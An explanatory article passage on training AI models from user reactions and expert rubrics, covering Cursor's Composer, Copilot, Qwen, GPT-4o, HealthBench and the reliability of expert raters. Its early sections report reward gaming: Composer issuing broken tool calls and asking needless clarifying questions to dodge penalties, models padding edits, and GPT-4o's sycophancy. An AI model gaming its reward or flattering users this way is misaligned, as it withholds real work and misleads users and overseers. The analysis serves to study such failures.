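The company then ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do. For Composer 1.5 it reports these changes:

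| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was also 10% faster, and shorter waits may have reduced complaints. Cursor doesn't publish its reward formula, but lasting edits and fewer complaints seem close to what it rewards. If so, the gains show that training improved the behavior it rewarded, and a separate measure, such as bugs found later in the code users kept, would be more informative.

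### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, its training pipeline discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The mechanism was presumably indirect, since a discarded example doesn't change the weights. Valid attempts at a hard task mostly fail, so training makes them less likely, which makes other responses more likely. Those included broken calls, which training never directly made less likely. Engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

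The other trick was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depends on Composer's edits, and a response without an edit can't be penalised for bad code, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. No single question looks suspicious, because asking is appropriate when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never began to favour editing again, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

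In both cases the rule penalised bad work but not missing work. A surgeon can improve her patients' survival rate in the same way, by declining the hardest operations.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to game its reward in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture this. The clarifying questions were discovered because someone was monitoring the edit rate. The company's account mentions no complaints about them, and users may well just answer a polite question instead of complaining.

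### Learning from the code that stays

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats the code that a programmer finally leaves in place as the correct answer, rather than using ratings. The paper is about code completion, where a model proposes the next piece of a program as someone types. Tencent's completion tool, CodeBuddy, has more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each trigger an average of 273 requests a day.

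When a request arrives, the system records the text just before and just after the cursor. As long as both passages stay in the file and the programmer is working between them, the system treats the code as unfinished. Once she moves to another file or changes one of the passages, it takes whatever is now between them as her final version. This may be the model's suggestion, a corrected form of it, or something she wrote herself. Another language model trims the code to the piece she needed when the request was made, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to suggest that piece in that place. For every ten examples that contain code, about one contains none, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing.

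Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that it didn't raise its acceptance rate just by offering only short, safe suggestions. The team kept improving its pipeline throughout those months, so this was not a controlled comparison. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the new one.

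GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, uses customer behaviour less directly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a model that proposes edits anywhere in a program. During reinforcement learning, a language model grades these edits, and customer behaviour helps to correct the grader. The teams looked for disagreements between the grader's verdicts and recorded cases in which users had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, or in which that model had made none. An AI agent then rewrote the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader's wrongful rejections had fallen by 8.4% and its wrongful approvals by 1.1%. These gains are modest, and the teams measured them on the same recordings they had used for the corrections.

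When the teams tried a simpler reward, a bonus for responses that contained several edits, the results were worse. Models began to pad their responses with meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The teams dropped the bonus, although the comparison was informal, with nine models in each group.

Copilot also provides the clearest evidence that users react to more than the quality of an answer. In one experiment, the teams kept the model fixed but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Training on the raw dismissals would have penalised the model for a fault in the editor.

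### Turning complaints into labels

*The Verification Horizon* calls users "the most faithful verifiers", because the intent is their own and a test can only approximate it. To train on users' judgement, the Qwen Team collected conversations between senior software engineers at its own company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each exchange according to the engineer's reaction. It had to cite the words that supported its label and choose neutral when in doubt.

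The 125,528 conversations yielded 535,737 labels. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When a tool works, engineers rarely praise it and usually just give it the next task. Most of the usable feedback is therefore complaints, mostly about code that didn't work (56.6%) or misunderstood requests (21.1%).

If the engineer objected even though the assistant had done exactly what he asked, the labelling model recorded the objection and marked it as unreasonable, whereas a thumbs-down would not show whether the complaint was fair.

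The team deliberately did not train a reward model on these labels. Users' intentions are so varied, it argues, that any reward model would compress them into a crude copy, which a stronger language model would learn to exploit. It compared three ways of using the conversations directly. Plain fine-tuning ignores the labels and imitates all of the assistant's work. Reweighted fine-tuning imitates approved work slightly more strongly and rejected work slightly less, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The third method, Span-KTO, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For each stretch of work that a user approved or rejected, it computes

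r = log P(stretch, model in training) − log P(stretch, frozen copy)

Training pushes r above a running average for approved stretches and below it for rejected ones. The model still imitates the neutral work. Percentages of tasks solved, or of points scored on OctoBench:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning without labels | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to public software) | 54.2 | 59.8 |
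| Aone-bench (the company's own software tasks) | 14.8 | 28.1 |
| OctoBench (following instructions while coding) | 62.3 | 67.4 |

Reweighting helped less and was easy to get wrong. When the team dropped the rejected work altogether, the average score on three software-repair benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, which suggests that even sessions ending in a complaint contain a lot of competent work.

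SWE-bench Verified scores a repair by running tests, so a model can't raise its score by flattering users. The result is therefore good evidence that users' reactions can improve a model's real work. The users were senior engineers, though, who can tell working code from broken code. The labelling model was also given the assistant's work, not just the engineer's reply, so part of the signal may have been its own assessment of the work. The team could test this by having it label the same work without the replies.

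### Does the user add anything the model lacks?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, come closer to separating the user's contribution from the model's. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and planted faults of four kinds, which gave them 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account. Two models then tried to repair the answers, once without help and once with a simulated user comment that explained the fix. The team repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using what the users had actually written. Percentages of faults repaired:

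| Faults | Model making the repair | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 |
| Real | Qwen3 8B | 26 | 53 |

In a smaller test on planted faults, telling the model only that something was wrong also raised the repair rate, by 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

Automatic judges were surprisingly unreliable at recognising corrected answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the fault. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the judge picked the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases with planted faults and only 34% of cases with real ones. Otherwise it chose the faulty answer or declared a tie. It seemed to favour changes of style over substance. Faults that were harder to fix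 also made judging harder. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, chose correctly in 87.7% of cases with faults it could fix unaided, and in 72.2% of cases with faults it could fix only after feedback.

A developer who uses a language model to judge whether user feedback improved the answers may therefore find no improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers dismissed such feedback as too noisy to use.

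The results on planted faults are more reliable because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check of whether a repair had worked (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. The check on those cases also asked whether a revision had addressed the user's complaint, which favours revisions written after reading the complaint. The 34% figure thus depends on a doubtful check. The team speculates that user feedback contains knowledge missing from the models' weights, but it tested only revisions, not training.

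About half of the real complaints were unsuitable for general training because they applied only to the person who made them. In the paper's example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. That helps the model correct the recipe, but training on it would teach the model to give everyone vegan pasta recipes.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

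Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the company trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He thinks this model was too easy to over-optimise against, because reinforcement learning raises whichever of several rewards is easiest to increase. He understands why frustrated users click thumbs down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A rater who did not write the prompt has less reason to side with the user.

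OpenAI gave more weight to good automatic scores and a favourable A/B test than to the testers' vague unease, and decided to launch. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the hands-on testers named it as a problem, and some worried more about a change in tone and style.

The A/B result deserved less weight than it got. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the company had just begun to train on those ratings. Because the model had been trained to please users, their approval was hardly independent evidence that it was good for them.

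Users' reactions, which had helped to cause the fault, also helped to reveal it. OpenAI rolled the update back after a weekend of watching usage and user feedback.

Microsoft faced a similar conflict with Copilot. In one round of experiments, two candidate models met all the numerical criteria, including those of a live A/B test. Further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The Copilot teams kept working on the model and built 19 test cases from failures their staff had found, which they used to screen later versions. Their testers could identify problems more easily than OpenAI's, because a misplaced line of code is much easier to point out than a tone that feels wrong.

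In the week after the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. Those tests can catch a flattering model before launch, but they don't make ratings a better training signal. The Claude.ai ratings in *Who's in Charge?* showed the same weakness in 2026.

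### A result or a feeling

Users can judge a model accurately in one setting and reward flattery in another, because their feedback reflects different things. An engineer who tells the assistant to undo a change has usually seen the code fail, or knows that it will. Someone who gives a thumbs up to reassuring advice is reporting how the advice felt to read, and may not discover the harm until long after the chat, like the television buyers who rated the shop before delivery.

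One way to sort feedback signals is by whether a wrong but pleasing answer would produce them too. Such an answer can easily get a thumbs up. Wrong code can often get accepted too, because the programmer has only glanced at it. Copilot's developers also count how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. The later count is better, but a programmer may not have run the program by then, and longer suggestions raise both counts even if users keep the same proportion. Code that only looks right is much less likely to survive after someone has run it.

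A user's reply may report a result, such as "It crashes on empty files", or a feeling, such as "too curt". A rephrased request usually shows that the model misunderstood the first one. A thumbs down is more useful than a thumbs up because it usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

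A user's feelings about a response still matter when, for example, they ask for a kinder version of a letter, because success depends largely on whether it seems kind to them. Problems arise when a developer uses that feeling as a proxy for whether an answer is true, or whether the user will be glad of it next month.

The value of a recorded result also depends on the judgment of the person who accepted it. Dong and colleagues concede that the code a programmer leaves in place may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack, and the record looks the same for a hack as for a well-made function. A beginner may see that the program runs and keep a line that a senior engineer would delete because it opens a security hole, and the training data will then record that line as a success.

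## How does a professional's review become a change in the model?

Professionals and ordinary users often disagree about which answer is better. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions for which users had already compared two chatbot answers, and had three physicians judge each pair. The physicians chose the answer the user had preferred only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. They agreed with one another more often than with the users.

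A professional can pass on her judgement in several ways, and some of them lose much of what she knows:

| What the expert does | What the developer receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects a draft | A yes or no | Whether this answer goes out; the model, if someone trains on the verdicts |
| Edits a draft | The changed words, usually without a reason | This answer; the model, if someone collects the drafts and the edited versions |
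| Writes a model answer | One good answer, with no sign of which parts matter | The model, through supervised fine-tuning |
| Ranks two answers | Which is better, but not why | The model, through a reward model or direct preference optimisation |
| Writes a critique | The fault, and perhaps its cause and remedy | This answer; the model, if training uses the critique or the revision |
| Writes a rubric | What any good answer to this question needs, and how much each item matters | The model, which can earn a score on every new attempt |

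An edit also contains a ranking, since the expert presumably prefers her own version to the draft.

### Approving, editing and writing answers

Approval before use protects the patient or client, but it is hard to tell from approvals how good the reviewers are. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That figure doesn't show how many errors they missed, because a response with an unnoticed error counts as safe. To measure that, someone has to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

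Editing helps only if the editor can improve the draft. OpenAI tested this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations published in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who wrote without a draft scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the doctors.

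If a physician's answer is worse than the model's own, training the model to imitate it makes the model worse. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI was testing its own product, but if the results are roughly right, physicians now teach such a model more by judging its answers than by writing their own.

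### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric lets an expert judge answers that nobody has written yet. In reinforcement learning, it takes the place of the reward model:

1. Someone writes criteria for one question and gives each a number of points, with negative points for harmful content.
2. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each of the trained model's answers meets.
3. A program adds up the points and divides them by the highest possible total. This is HealthBench's rule, as *TheraAgent* (2026) describes it.

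Suppose a question about a prescription has three criteria. An answer earns 5 points if it sets the dose by weight and 3 if it asks about kidney function, and it loses 8 if it recommends an unsafe combination of drugs. The highest possible total is 8. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares a group of answers to the same question. Those with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely:

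advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

| Answer | Dose by weight | Asks about kidneys | Unsafe combination | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 5/8 | 0.51 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 8/8 | 1.39 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0/8 | −0.95 |
| D | No | No | No | 0/8 | −0.95 |

Answer C is careful except for one dangerous recommendation, and D may be a single line telling the patient to ask someone else. Both score zero, so training discourages them equally. The algorithm receives only that score, not the judge's three verdicts, which identified the faulty part of C. It also applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so the correct dose and the sensible question about kidneys in C become less likely along with the dangerous recommendation.

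In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, and it allows a judge to mark C below D. But nobody can trace the mark back to a criterion.

Even a crude sum of points has an advantage over a pass or fail. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For G answers that each pass with probability p, the chance of this is

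p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 10% chance of passing a question and gives eight answers, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail. When training works by comparing the answers' scores, eight identical scores teach the model nothing, and this happens often on the questions it finds hard. Partial credit can give a near miss a higher score than a complete failure.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turned expert reviews into a training reward at Vanguard, an investment company. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, the team checked that a judge using these criteria could reproduce the experts'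 ranking. The final reward combined the rubric score with a graded measure of the search results. Rewards differed within 44% of groups of rewrites, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and the model found the right passage among the top three results up to 6% more often.

The experiment doesn't isolate the experts' contribution, because the graded search measure also gives partial credit. The method is meant for finance, but the test used general questions from a public collection.

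Rubrics can also help where an answer is clearly right or wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining rubrics with right-or-wrong rewards outperformed using either alone. A rubric can penalise a faulty step in a proof even when the proof ends in the correct number.

### How physicians built HealthBench

Much of this research relies on HealthBench for its rubrics or its final test. OpenAI compiled it over a year with 262 physicians from 60 countries. *Dissecting HealthBench*, an independent analysis, counts 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and OpenAI reported that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other.

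The successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), collects tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work. OpenMFM's summary of the paper, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes three phases of review. One physician held the conversation, wrote the rubric and rated the response from 1 to 7. Another checked that the case was realistic and difficult and that the rubric was sound. A final review settled any ambiguities. Of 15,079 candidates, 525 entered the benchmark, and about a third of those came from physicians deliberately trying to make the model fail.

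Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark deducts 1.47 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. A 4,000-character answer loses almost 6 points.

Physicians from the right specialty, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7 on these tasks, and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians' low score is odd because other doctors wrote the criteria. Perhaps physicians leave out things their colleagues consider essential, or the rubrics require more than a doctor would normally write. Either way, training a model on doctors' answers would teach it different things than training it on their rubrics.

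A developer who keeps the verdict on each criterion of a rubric can also see where a model is weak. *InclusionMed* (2026) sorted the criteria of HealthBench Professional by what they check and compared ten leading models. Seven of the ten scored lowest on asking for missing information, where the median model earned 66.1% of the available weight, compared with 79.7% for adapting advice to the patient's circumstances and local resources. A developer can act on this by adding training cases in which the right response is a question.

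OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria. It says researchers use these to measure answers and find weaknesses, but doesn't say whether the rubrics also serve as rewards in training.

### Do physicians have to write the rubrics?

Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of expert and automatic feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria:

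| What the model trained on | Test score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark, without guidance | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark, after comparison with the expert answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that had not seen the expert answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that had seen the expert answer | 35.9% |

The 1.1-point gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much, and Gunjal and colleagues call the results comparable. Access to an expert's answer improved the model-written rubrics, so they still relied on human expertise. Training a model to imitate the same kind of answer helped far less. However, the test itself consists of rubrics, which favours models trained on them.

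Lyu and colleagues also got disappointing results from imitation. They fine-tuned a small model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written with access to the physicians' rubrics and ideal answers. The small model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions, but it showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

Physicians then corrected rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1, which had 7 to 20 criteria per question. One physician marked what was wrong, vague or missing, and a second audited the changes. Both had to accept the result, and they did so in the first round for 75.3% of the rubrics. Training on this material raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%.

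The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this work, at $24 an hour. That is 5.4 minutes per question, split among three physicians who compared the two answers, one who reviewed the rubric and another who audited it. Each step must have taken about a minute on average. This seems very quick for checking up to 20 medical criteria, and some drafts may have passed without much scrutiny.

In other experiments, models write all the training rubrics, and physicians' criteria are used only in the final test. *RubricHub* (2026) replaced the training rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with its own model-written ones, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. *Rubricon* (2026) used the same recipe to train one model on rubrics from each of two automatic generators, and the rubrics from its own generator gave better results at every checkpoint. The same judge model graded both training and the test,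 so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge tends to score highly. *MetaRubric* (2026), by contrast, starts from the physicians' criteria and points, but it made only one training run per configuration, so chance could explain small differences.

These results show that a better model-written rubric trains a better model, but not that such rubrics contain everything a physician would include. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics directly with physician-written ones and found that the model-written rubrics captured the general intent but missed much of the fine clinical detail.

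Expert input may matter most in writing penalties. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the penalty criteria from a set of model-written rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. In *RubricHub*, training worked better without penalties. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor penalties because anticipating the most dangerous mistakes takes clinical experience.

One of their published examples supports this. A man's blood is dangerously acidic, and the usual formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but it is safe to give only about 150 in the first four hours. The model-written rubric awards up to 22 points and deducts only 1 if an answer gives the full 780 units without mentioning the risk.

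An answer that recommends all 780 units could still earn 8 points for the formula and the patient's figures, and finish with a score of 7 out of 22. A physician would probably have set a penalty large enough to cancel those 8 points.

### Testing a rubric against its author

An expert can also write a rubric that doesn't match her own judgement. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested for this at Canvas Medical, whose software writes medical notes from recorded consultations. A clinician compared three to five notes on the same consultation, chose the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. A judge model used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

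When tested, only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics reproduced a choice that their own author had made, although the total may include early drafts that the clinicians later improved. A developer who trains on untested rubrics could be rewarding something the expert never wanted.

The team kept 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases and used them to test changes to the product. The first version had a median score of 84.0%. After three rounds of changes to the prompts and the system's structure, the median was still between 83.3% and 83.9%, and the team could see this lack of improvement without having a clinician reread the notes. Switching to newer language models raised the median to 94.7%.

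### Comments that lead to a change

A critique is most useful when it identifies the error, shows where it is and explains how to fix it. For the child's overdose, a reviewer might write, "The second line treats 31 pounds as 31 kilograms, so convert the weight first."

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RBTACT*, looked at which comments people actually act on. They used public reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where authors reply to their reviewers. GPT-5 split the reviews into single comments, matched each to the authors' reply, and sorted the replies into five categories:

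1. The authors have made a concrete revision.
2. They give a specific plan for one.
3. They vaguely promise to revise.
4. They defend the paper without changing it.
5. They deflect the point.

This produced 75,542 matched comments from 4,825 papers. GPT-5's categories agreed with human judgement in 89% of the cases that people checked. When two comments concerned the same aspect of the same paper, such as its experiments, the one that led to more change became the preferred example. The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reviewers' comments, then trained it on 21,822 of these preferences. Experienced reviewers rated the resulting comments on 50 new papers, from 1 to 5:

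| Model | Actionability | Relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on comments only | 3.28 | 4.70 | 4.24 |
| Then trained on authors' reactions | 3.46 | 4.76 | 4.26 |
| GPT-5-chat | 3.38 | 4.98 | 4.47 |

Training on the authors' reactions made the model's comments somewhat more actionable. Its lead over the much larger GPT-5-chat is small, however, and the raters found GPT-5-chat's comments more helpful overall. The raters only read the new comments, and nobody revised a paper in response to them, so the test lacks the signal used in training.

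Wu and colleagues acknowledge that authors may promise changes for strategic reasons during a review and never make them, that the study's data come mainly from computer science, and that the model can suggest precise changes that are impossible to carry out. Another difficulty is that authors can easily add a missing comparison but will probably defend a paper whose central idea is criticized, even if the criticism is right. Comparing comments on the same aspect reduces this bias, and the team found in a further analysis that the gains did not come only from minor issues.

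### What expert reviewers cost

Companies now recruit professionals in large numbers to do this work. In a February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold cites an analyst's estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. Mercor, one of the larger recruiters, works with tens of thousands of experts and pays out more than $1 million a day. Some earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Software engineers are most in demand, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law.

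At Mercor, experts consult others in their field to write a rubric, then use it to grade a model's responses. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician, draws on cases from her career and asks the model questions as both a patient and a doctor. She told Gold that the model's answers sometimes include things she would have missed. When an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

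These rates explain much of the interest in rubrics. At $200 an hour, five minutes of expert review for each of 800,000 training answers would cost about $13 million. Spending five minutes writing a rubric for each of the 100,000 questions behind those answers would cost $1.7 million, and the rubrics could be reused for the next model. The saving depends on a judge model that applies the rubrics properly and on experts who can write a usable one in five minutes.

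Paying experts doesn't help much when they want different things. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Brendan Foody, the company's chief executive, says this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny. He now thinks the work needs experts who know the humour of each place.

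## When is an expert's judgement reliable enough to correct a model?

If two psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot's answer to a suicidal person is safe, one of them may be wrong, whereas comedians who disagree about a joke may simply have different tastes. If one psychiatrist is wrong, a developer who trains a model on both their ratings will train it on the mistake too. Even a licensed psychiatrist with twenty years of practice can make such mistakes, because people learn far less from experience in some kinds of work than in others.

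### Where experience turns into skill

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition was often excellent. The two psychologists expected to disagree about experts, but they reached a shared account in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They describe an expert's intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. This intuition becomes skilled only if the environment contains cues that reliably go with certain outcomes and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

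Nurses who care for newborn babies in intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, and researchers had to draw out the cues by asking about particular cases. (Someone like this may judge an answer very well and still write a poor rubric.)

Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. More practice wouldn't have helped, because experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

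Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Robin Hogarth calls an environment kind if its feedback is accurate and wicked if it teaches false lessons. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who felt the tongues of patients on his ward, without washing his hands in between, and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions were often right because he was infecting the patients himself.

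James Shanteau reviewed which professions show real expertise. Experienced livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices and much less so on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such a mixture is normal, which means that a developer has to ask about the task as well as the profession:

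| Task | Are there reliable cues? | When does the expert learn the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a program | Yes, most faults can be reproduced | Within seconds or minutes |
| Diagnosing a disease | Often for common diseases, less so for rare ones | After hours or months, or never if the patient goes elsewhere |
| Advising a therapy client | Some for the client's reaction, weaker ones for recovery | At once for the reaction, late and unclearly for recovery |
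| Forecasting a policy's effects in ten years | Hardly any | After ten years, if the effects can be separated from everything else |

A therapist who approves a chatbot's advice can probably judge how a client would receive it. Her work has given her much less chance to learn whether such advice helps a year later, and she approves it before seeing its effects.

Reviewing a model's answers also differs from practising a profession. A doctor who grades chatbot answers never examines the user and rarely finds out what happened next, so she can grade thousands of answers without improving. The two conditions matter less when a reviewer has time to run the code or look up the guideline, because she relies less on intuition.

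An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them.

Experts also contradict themselves when they see the same case twice. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to sort patients into two diagnoses. A researcher then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same weights every time. In a later review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, statistical rules were more accurate than clinicians in 63 and less accurate in only 8. Many of those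 tasks had weak cues, so the result is weak evidence about work like debugging.

### Agreement is not correctness

Often nobody knows the right answer, so researchers check whether experts agree. In the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who can apply for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because the citizen would miss the deadline. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, for example if all five of them forget about deadlines.

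Low agreement is more informative. When experts contradict each other on a question with one right answer, some of them must be wrong. But the percentage of cases on which they agree can look impressive by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two doctors each approve about 82% of a chatbot's answers. If each approved answers at random at that rate, both would approve 67% and both would reject 3%, so they would agree 70% of the time. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, meaning they achieved only a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

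Correcting for chance agreement matters most when reviewers approve nearly everything. In the trial of ChatGPT for Clinicians, the approval rate was 99.6%. Two people who each approved responses at random at that rate would agree 99.2% of the time.

Developers don't always correct agreement rates for chance. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report agreement, Ouyang and colleagues reported only the raw agreement, 72% to 77%, among the 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. If that figure refers to choices between two answers, where chance alone gives 50%, kappa would be between 0.44 and 0.54. OpenAI later found that HealthBench's grader agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, but this result is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the doctors agree.

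The studies below use two related measures. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less than they would by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

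In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had written to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric, practised together for 90 minutes, and didn't know which model had written each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

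The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Pooled over all eight qualities, it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists differed more over answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than over answers about attention-deficit disorder. The gaps were moderate in absolute terms, with ratings deviating by about half a point on average. The ICC may be low partly because most answers were fairly good, which left few differences to detect.

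The worst result was for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. She said in an interview that she gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither view.

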